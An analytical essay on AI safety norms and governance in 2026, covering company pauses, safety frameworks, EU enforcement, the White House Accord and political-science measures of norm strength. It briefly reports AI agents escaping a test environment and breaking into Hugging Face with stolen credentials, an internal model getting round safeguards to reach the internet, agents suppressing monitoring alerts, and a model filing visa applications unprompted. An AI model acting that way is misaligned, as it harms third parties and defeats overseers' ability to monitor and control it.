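OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is closer to a test of a written rule. On 6 August 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, and disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path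 to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay rather than ordinary preparation. The drawbacks that continued after the release are easier to verify. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, and that they then stop the task altogether for customers who use Astra through their own software. Those customers can see when the safeguards stop a task, and they can switch to another provider.

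The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI followed its framework in August, shortly after disbanding the team that had applied it.

### The training pauses

Companies have also slowed the training of models that were far from release. After the July break-in described below, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much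 computing power as the activity it monitored.

Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents with its own agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that the company had moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic also suspended outside cyber evaluations of models before release. The suspension made the company safer in one way but also less open to outside checks.

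In September OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not begin pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

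Sceptics have offered several explanations that don't depend on a norm. Semafor argued that for an AI company "safety is the product", because OpenAI won't survive if its agents are unreliable. This fits the August pause well. An agent that breaks into other companies is a commercial problem, and responding visibly offered an unusually large gain in reputation, so under the payoff table even an insincere company might have paused.

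TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. The dates suggest that the threat didn't start the company's research slowdown. The Sanders post in TechSpot's article is dated 10 August, but OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that month that the company was "consciously slowing down research". The threat could still have made the slowdown longer or more public.

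A third explanation is that talk of slowing down protects the leaders from challengers. Trent (2026) made this case in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, after Amodei called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The suspicion is reasonable when proposed rules would bind everyone, but it is a weaker explanation for a delay that a company imposes on itself, since that gives challengers time to catch up.

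Anthropic's November delay is therefore the most informative of the pauses, provided the company's account is accurate. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it, and no published threshold required it. But outsiders don't know when the training would otherwise have started. A company that was waiting for new chips, for example, could announce the same delay and be praised for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, which roughly matches the record above.

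### Who objects to a breach

A norm also depends on what happens to a company that falls short of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment during an evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also gained access to four other services. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models could use tools. It brought in outside investigators and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), began rewriting its framework. The company never suggested that agents should be free to do such things or that the public had no right to ask about them.

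Rival companies did not make much of OpenAI's failure. Anthropic and Meta were badly placed to criticise because they had had incidents of their own. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Pachocki later wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd once one takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026).

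This was a kind of peer pressure, but it was aimed at the whole industry. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account of a cascade, peers single out the violator, which nobody did here. The letter may still have changed conduct. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter, although OpenAI had stopped some of its work immediately after the break-in. Adler welcomed the pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

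Employees have more leverage than most outsiders because companies compete to hire them. Amodei says that when a responsible practice draws recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, norms can spread between AI companies through recruitment. However, Amodei has the strongest motive to believe this, and candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to flatter it.

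There is little evidence about investors. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, quoted by Gallagher, predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because the people who finance huge training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars while they paused. Investors will apparently accept a pause of a few weeks, and may even prefer it to another break-in, but their response to a year-long pause is untested.

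On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, calls it a public nuisance under state law, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

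The lawsuit matters for voluntary pledges because Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, an insincere company that signs a pledge would then risk damages for promises it doesn't keep. The payoffs in the first row of the table would start to differ between sincere and insincere companies.

But a company can reduce that risk by promising and disclosing less. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another company might well advise against publishing such reports. The case could therefore strengthen the norm of testing models safely but weaken the norm of publishing the results.

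### Erosion or correction

A weakened policy such as Anthropic's could mean either that the norm is eroding because it has begun to cost money, or that the company is replacing a rule that didn't work.

Karnofsky makes the best case that the change was a correction. He argues that the old policy did a lot of good while its requirements were achievable, as with ASL-3. At higher levels, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have meant a ruinous pause, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but a rule that gives a company a reason to misjudge its own models may be worse than a looser rule with honest measurement. He also points out that METR's original proposal for such policies, in 2023, already allowed a company to continue if careless rivals were continuing.

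But a company using that exception was supposed to state explicitly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy has a milder requirement, a regular risk report that discusses any gap between the company's safeguards and what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause at a time when it expected the promise might soon apply, as Hermle and Leicht had predicted.

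The timing of a revision doesn't show whether a company is eroding a norm or correcting it, because people tend to discover that a rule is unworkable at about the time it starts to work against their interests. The direction of later amendments is a better guide. Erosion should make each revision looser than the last, whereas a correction should tighten some parts and loosen others. So far Anthropic's amendments are mixed. In April 2026 it gave the trust that appoints some of its directors the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. In July it specified that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI was dramatically speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. There is a case for that change, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

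Anthropic has paused or postponed training twice since it gave up its promise to do so, which suggests that the revision of its policy was a correction, at least for short delays. But it hasn't yet faced the multi-year pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, so the part of the norm it dropped remains untested.

Researchers can also test whether companies are sincere when they make the argument about competitors. A company that won't pause alone but sincerely wants everyone to slow down should slow down when its rivals do, while one that uses the argument as an excuse should use a rival's pause to get ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down between August and November 2026, which is consistent with sincerity. But both had had alarming incidents and were seeking investment, so they may have been reacting to similar pressures rather than to each other. It would be a better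 test if one company paused for a reason the other didn't share.

Outsiders would also need a way to check that a pause was real. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have much the same access as employees. They could compare the training schedule before and after an announcement, and check whether the company used the time for the safety work it had promised.

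The next piece of evidence will probably be OpenAI's rewritten framework. The company has just followed its rule on critical capabilities to its own disadvantage. If the new version keeps that rule strong enough that it could stop another release, Anthropic's revision will look more like one company fixing its own policy. If OpenAI replaces the rule with a promise that depends on what its rivals do, two of the leading developers will have made their duty to halt depend on each other's actions.

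## What governments do after signing

AI companies that have loosened their promises to halt say they can't stop alone while their rivals carry on. A government can answer that argument by passing a law that binds the rivals too. Its actions after signing a safety declaration are therefore evidence of its commitment, and they also affect how hard it is for companies to keep their promises.

Signing takes a minister's trip and some lawyers' time. Passing a law requires a majority, often against heavy lobbying, and the law stays in force after an election unless it is repealed. Money for a testing institute has to come out of another budget. Inspection powers carry a political risk, because the regulator may find that a company the government is proud of has broken the rules. A government that signed only for publicity would avoid most of these later steps.

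But a government can stop short of enforcement at any of these steps. Legislators can pass a law but fund too few people to apply it. A regulator can have plenty of staff but no right to inspect companies, or it may have both and still never use its powers.

### The institutes and the later summits

The clearest follow-through on the Bletchley Declaration was the founding of public institutes to test frontier models. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023. The British government had already set aside £100 million for the task force that became its institute, while Congress gave the American one up to $10 million for 2024.

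Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, treats the new names as part of a wider retreat from the word "safety". The summits dropped the word too, going from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

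An institute's name is weak evidence of what it does, though. After its renaming, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. More companies now give the American government early access than when its institute had "safety" in its name. The agreements are voluntary, so they depend on the companies' continued goodwill.

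Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security. The closest thing to an American explanation is Vice President Vance's speech at the summit, which warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington. Britain's renaming of the institute three days later fits its stated concern about national security. But the governing party had also promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

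The New Delhi text, with its emphasis on growth and access, left governments little about safety to follow through on.

### How the duty to publish a safety framework became law

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic had first done in September 2023. That promise has gone a good deal further than the summit declarations. California legislators were already working on a much stronger bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on auditors and firms that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report instead.

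That report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and testing by outsiders. A month later the European Union completed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers of the most powerful models to write a "Safety and Security Framework". Newsom signed a lighter bill, S.B. 53, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. One company's policy had become law in two large states in a little over two years.

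| Text | Who needs a framework | Who gets to see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed | The public, apart from sensitive details | None |
| EU code, July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The regulator in full, the public in summary where necessary | Fines under the AI Act, of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million |
| California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
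| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats |

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. By June 2026, three other American states had approved or were considering similar bills.

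The more demanding norms have mostly failed to become law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown duty from S.B. 1047. In July 2025 legislators amended S.B. 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. The sponsors of RAISE began with a similar requirement and dropped it after fierce opposition. Both laws only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. The bill Illinois approved in 2026, however, makes outside evaluation compulsory. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome bills failed and that those matching what companies were already doing became law.

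Legislators have mostly turned the least demanding part of the Seoul promises into law. The new duty added little work for companies that already had a framework, but it matters more for companies that lag behind. xAI missed the Seoul deadline by about six months without any obvious consequence, while a large developer that did the same in California today would risk a fine. The laws also constrain the leading companies, which can still weaken their frameworks but can no longer withdraw them.

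The EU code comes closest to turning the promise to halt into law. A signatory must decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, and it may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. But each company sets its own level, which is also a weakness of the frameworks that companies wrote for themselves.

It is less clear how much the Seoul commitments contributed to this. The companies had their own policies, and EU legislators had agreed the AI Act, before the Seoul summit met. Anthropic published its proposal while the state bills were under discussion and said it aimed to influence them. CSIS calls the process a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which seems fair. The Seoul commitments probably helped by giving legislators a text that most of the affected companies had already signed, so those companies could hardly call the basic duty unworkable.

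A successful law also makes some of the evidence less informative. A framework revealed at least a little about the company that wrote it when publication was voluntary, but now that publication is compulsory, it may show only that the company is complying with the law. Researchers looking for internalisation will have to study what companies do beyond the legal minimum, or in places where no such law applies.

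### Who signed the EU code

The AI Act is binding, but signing the code is voluntary. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company can satisfy the Act without signing. Signing mainly gives a company an easier way to show that it complies.

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese companies were on the list. Many of the other signatories were small European firms whose models are not nearly powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so they gave up little by signing.

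Readers can easily confuse this list with the signatories of a second EU code, which covers marking AI-generated content. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the second code by August 2026, but that larger number is not evidence about frontier safety.

### What the EU has enforced so far

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No other government that took part in the summits has such extensive powers over frontier models, at least for safety purposes.

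The AI Office began by sending AI companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and more than 30 recipients, so the requests may have gone out in batches. They covered safety, security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and developers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions.

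The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who told reporters on 11 September that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had, which ones affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from that month in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Their appeal suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps.

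Four months is early to call this a failure. The first large fine under the EU's data protection law, against Google, came about eight months after that law took effect. A better reason for doubt is that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Act also generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. Europe's strongest regulator may therefore have had no clear authority over the year's best-known AI accident. According to the open letter, the most demanding duties also depend on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check.

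EU member states have been even slower than the AI Office. They had until August 2025 to name a contact point for supervising AI products, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had done so.

In 2026 the EU also postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties concern particular uses of AI, and the rules for frontier models became enforceable on schedule, so the delay does not show a retreat from the norms in the summit declarations. The same amendment added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse. Still, the delay shows that worries about competitiveness can move a legal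 deadline in Europe, which should lower confidence in the remaining deadlines.

### The White House Accord

The American government declined to sign in Paris but has since sponsored a pledge by six companies, the White House Accord of September 2026. The White House now lists SpaceX among the six in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

The Accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. The table lists these dates beside the original promises.

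| Layer of control promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
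| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

There is no penalty for missing any of these dates. Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Those present disagreed about what they had achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the text as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

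All the December deadlines can be met with little scrutiny of the companies. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards", which leaves the companies to write the rules that their auditors will check. It also doesn't promise that the public will see an audit. A company could meet its commitment by hiring a friendly consultant on 30 December and showing that person very little.

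The Accord's four layers also overlap with existing commitments under the EU code. Signatories to that code already commit to assigning four kinds of responsibility for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These correspond roughly to the Accord's board committee, internal controls, internal team and auditor. Four of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had accepted the EU's version a year earlier. The Accord's additions are a firmer promise of an outside auditor and the signatures of Meta, which had refused the EU code, and Nvidia.

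The administration has, however, taken steps beyond hosting a lunch. On 4 October, Trump named the heads of the task force, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group, officially the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). By then it had taken its first "action", after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications to the State Department (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

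The Trade Commission's place on the task force may matter because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. A dated public promise to hire an auditor is much easier to test for deception than a general promise to be careful. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on that kind of argument. It is unclear whether the commission would sue over these promises, since its chairman helped arrange them.

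As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed. Once they do, the auditors' names and contracts will be more informative than the number of companies that complied on time. Letting an auditor see unreleased models and publish criticism would be a real concession. Meta's choice will be especially interesting because it had accepted the least beforehand.

### Do declarations prepare the way for law or replace it?

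In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that issuing so many declarations is doing harm. He compares them to money, which loses value when a central bank prints more of it and the economy produces no more goods. Similarly, each declaration has less effect on what people expect and do when governments issue more of them and build nothing to enforce them. The first may set an agenda and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, people mostly learn that governments can't do more than issue declarations.

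Unlike the boy in Aesop's fable, who lies, those who cry wolf in Floridi's version are warning of a real danger from AI each time, and people ignore them because they have learned that nobody will act on the warnings. Meanwhile, the incentives don't change. Governments and companies lose nothing by joining a declaration and would be embarrassed to refuse, so they join and change very little. Floridi also criticizes the declarations on moral grounds, for creating what he calls a "governance illusion". People who don't follow the subject see all this activity, assume that somebody is in charge, and press less hard for binding rules than they would if there were no declarations.

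The opposing view is that soft texts prepare the way for hard law, and Floridi accepts that some do. He calls these "iterative" and the others "substitutive". The EU's data protection law followed decades of non-binding frameworks that shaped its content, and the AI Act drew on principles from two expert groups, one of which he led. Four features suggest that a text is of the iterative kind:

- it has an expiry date or a review mechanism;
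- it explicitly prepares for a binding text, with a timetable;
- it gives specific duties to identifiable actors;
- it requires some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of the four is almost certainly substitutive, but having all four does not guarantee that a text will have any effect. Floridi finds the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles because governments in the OECD were already reviewing one another's policies.

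For Seoul, however, he judges the ministers' statement. The companies' commitments from the same summit do better on his test, since they named 16 companies and gave each a deadline to publish a framework. They set no timetable for a law, but California made part of them law 16 months later. The White House Accord resembles them. It names six companies and requires reports, though only to each company's own board, and it says codifying the measures may "eventually" make sense, without giving a date.

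Floridi also says his view would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The safety framework is the best candidate so far, but it is inconclusive because he is writing about agreements between countries, and the laws in question belong to two American states and one bloc. The order of events doesn't prove influence either.

His own history of the technology industry can be read both ways. He argues that between 2004 and 2019 companies produced codes and ethics boards that changed little, and that European legislators then passed binding law. The codes may have supplied ideas for the law, or their obvious failure may have prompted it. Under either explanation we would expect law to follow pledges, but the two differ on whether another pledge would bring law closer.

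The governance illusion is the least supported part of the argument. After almost three years of declarations, most people in the September 2026 poll still worried about AI companies' safety efforts. Worries about AI and data centres then helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress in November, according to voter surveys in the Financial Times that Uuk cites. The declarations don't seem to have reassured voters. Floridi may be right about a less visible problem, though, which is that negotiating declarations takes time that campaigners and officials could spend working on laws.

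On the evidence here, the content of a text matters more than how many other texts exist. The summit declarations became vaguer as their number grew, and no legislature could have turned the New Delhi text into a duty on an AI developer. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was specific enough to copy into a bill. Floridi could correctly reply that such promises have so far been rare.

### Whether the United States and China have bound themselves

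No binding international agreement limits what the two critical states, the United States and China, may do with frontier AI. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, under President Biden, but is not bound by it because it has not ratified it. The convention also concerns human rights and democracy more than dangerous capabilities. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That norm is clear and important, but it was easy to accept because neither government wanted to hand over the decision and neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

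China signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and its domestic controls on AI are stricter than those of the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services and, in many cases, pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. Regulators can keep a model from the public, and companies take that power seriously. But the assessments largely look for content that the state objects to, so they show commitment to a different norm from AI safety. A framework that Chinese authorities published in September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, but only as guidance. Because regulators already examine models before release, they could add tests for dangerous capabilities fairly easily. A rule requiring those tests would be much better evidence than another signature that the safety norm is taking hold.

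In the United States, most of the binding law has come from the states, against the wishes of the federal government. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. CSIS describes the administration's main aim as winning a race against China, which applies the companies' argument about rivals to countries.

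The Trump administration came closest to a binding rule after Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April 2026 that it could find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering an order under which powerful models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump issued in June instead asks companies to voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release.

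Yet on 12 June the same government used its export control powers to block people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Washington evidently can restrict a frontier model at short notice when it sees a threat to national security, so keeping its other measures voluntary looks like a choice rather than a lack of means.

The administration has resisted further international commitments. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and acknowledges that Washington opposes international regulation. An international monitoring body could collect and publish information without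 the participation of the two countries where most frontier models are made, but it couldn't inspect the developers there.

American policy could change first in Congress. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A developer that ignored the board for a year could owe more than $90 million for one violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law. The bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Even a failed vote would record individual legislators' positions on a specific and expensive duty, which no American signature on a summit declaration has done.

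## Combining the indicators into one test

A vote for an expensive duty, a published framework and a delayed release are all evidence about AI safety norms, but some are much stronger than others and some largely repeat each other. To combine them, an analyst has to decide how much each should count. Political scientists have published several measures of norm strength that can help, although these were designed mainly for treaties and wars.

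### Published measures of a norm's strength

In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) judged norms by their specificity, durability and concordance. A specific norm states clearly what actors must and must not do. A durable norm has lasted a long time and survived violations. Concordance is high when governments widely accept the norm in treaties and diplomacy.

The norm that AI companies should publish and follow a safety framework would get mixed marks. The duty to publish is specific, but many of the frameworks' thresholds are vague. The norm is not yet durable, because Anthropic published the first framework only in 2023 and xAI missed the Seoul deadline without any obvious consequence. Concordance is high among American developers and low among Chinese ones.

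Legro's own results give reason not to rely on such marks. Legro studied rules meant to limit submarine attacks, the bombing of cities and chemical weapons in the Second World War. The rule against sinking merchant ships without warning was clear and widely accepted, but navies soon broke it. The main powers in Europe, however, did not use gas on the battlefield. Legro found that the cultures of the armed forces explained this difference better than the strength of the rules did. This suggests studying what an AI company's engineers routinely do before a release, as well as the quality of its written policy.

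Risse and Sikkink, in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, introduced a "spiral model" of how repressive governments come to accept human rights. A government first represses its critics, then denies that the norm applies to it, and later makes tactical concessions to relieve pressure. It may then accept the norm as valid, and finally follow it. Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview*, list the signs that a government has accepted a norm: it ratifies the relevant treaties and their optional protocols, changes its laws, sets up new institutions, and regularly refers to the norm in its own administration. They also count signing treaties among the tactical concessions, so a signature alone doesn't show that a government has moved beyond that stage.

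Governments have no treaty on frontier AI safety to ratify, but the other indicators are useful. The EU shows most of them, since it has a law, an office to apply it and officials who cite it. The American federal government has a testing institute but no binding safety law for frontier models, and its officials now use the language of safety less. China also has laws, institutions and official language, but they mostly support a norm about political content.

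Risse and Ropp extend the model to companies. They count a company as committed if it says it intends to treat a voluntary code as obligatory, which the Seoul signatories arguably did. They admit that their original work said too little about how actors move from commitment to compliance, the step most in doubt for AI companies.

Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon proposed a simpler measure in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021). They define a norm's strength as the extent of collective expectations about it, and assess that strength by how widely international actors agree with the norm and how far they have built it into international institutions. They applied the measure to two norms about dealing with past atrocities. Legal accountability became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong, while truth-seeking emerged later and remains weak. AI safety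 would probably score more like truth-seeking, because many governments agree in general terms that developers should manage severe risks, but no worldwide body can make developers do so.

Neither indicator includes conduct. That fits Finnemore and Sikkink's advice to measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, but it means a norm's score could rise while everyone ignored it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's measure, summarised by Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) in *Norms*, includes compliance, along with acceptance, implementation and third parties' reactions to violations. Simmons and Jo argue in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* that researchers should look beyond states, to rebel groups, campaigners and ordinary citizens. The equivalents for AI would include employees, customers and investors.

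How strong a norm looks can depend on which measure an analyst emphasises. The safety-framework norm looks fairly strong if the main measure is whether it has been written into law, but weak if the main measure is how others react to violations, since rival companies have hardly criticised one another's breaches. In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), Lesch and Zimmermann observe that different measures have often led researchers to competing conclusions.

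### Ten indicators, from weak to strong

The next table ranks indicators by how well they distinguish internalisation from endorsement that demands little of the signatory. The order is a judgement based on the weapons bans, the human rights studies and the AI record, and an indicator can rank higher or lower in a particular case.

| Indicator | Data source | Cheap endorsement predicts | Internalisation predicts | How it can mislead |
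|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a pledge | Lists of signatories | Signing almost any vague text | Signing specific texts, perhaps refusing vague ones | The text changes between summits |
| Publishing a safety framework | Company websites, METR's list | A late or vague document | A timely one with thresholds that outsiders can check | It covers other risks, or a law requires it |
| Scores from outside graders | Future of Life Institute, SaferAI | Good marks for disclosure, poor ones for halting | Good marks for both | Criteria change, and companies write for the grader |
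| The form of excuses | Statements after an alleged breach | The rule never quite applied | An admission and a repair | Words cost little |
| Condemnation by peers | Statements by rivals, employees and governments | Silence, or criticism that helps the critic | Criticism of a named violator, even an ally | Peers may object in private |
| Conduct before and after signing | Archived policies and test reports | No change | Improvement mainly in what the pledge covers | Companies prepare early, or mature anyway |
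| Conduct of non-signers | The same records for similar companies | They ignore the norm | They increasingly follow it too | They may have nothing to give up |
| Access for outsiders | Audit contracts and published audits | A friendly auditor who publishes nothing | Access to unreleased models and freedom to criticise | The contract may hide restrictions |
| Compliance under competitive pressure | Release dates, test reports, old versions of policies | Looser rules when a rival pulls ahead | The same tests and thresholds as before | The rival may not have been a real threat |
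| A costly delay that nobody else required | Schedules seen by outside evaluators | No delay, or one after a scandal | A delay even without an audience | Ordinary preparation can look like a delay |

The conduct of non-signers shows how far the norm has spread through a whole group, while most of the other indicators are about one company. If non-signers follow the norm and explain their lapses, as the United States did with landmines, the norm has influence beyond its signatories.

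An analyst can learn more from a company's excuse by separating the norm it cites from the action it thinks the norm requires. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, classifies disputes by whether the parties end up agreeing on the norm, the action, both or neither. Google and its critics agreed that a company should test again when a model is materially better, but disagreed about whether the updated Deep Think was. Such a dispute leaves the norm in place but doesn't settle what it means. Two companies could also agree on an action for different reasons. Both might delay a release, one to protect the public and the other because its product was unreliable, and it would be a mistake to count both delays as support for a safety norm.

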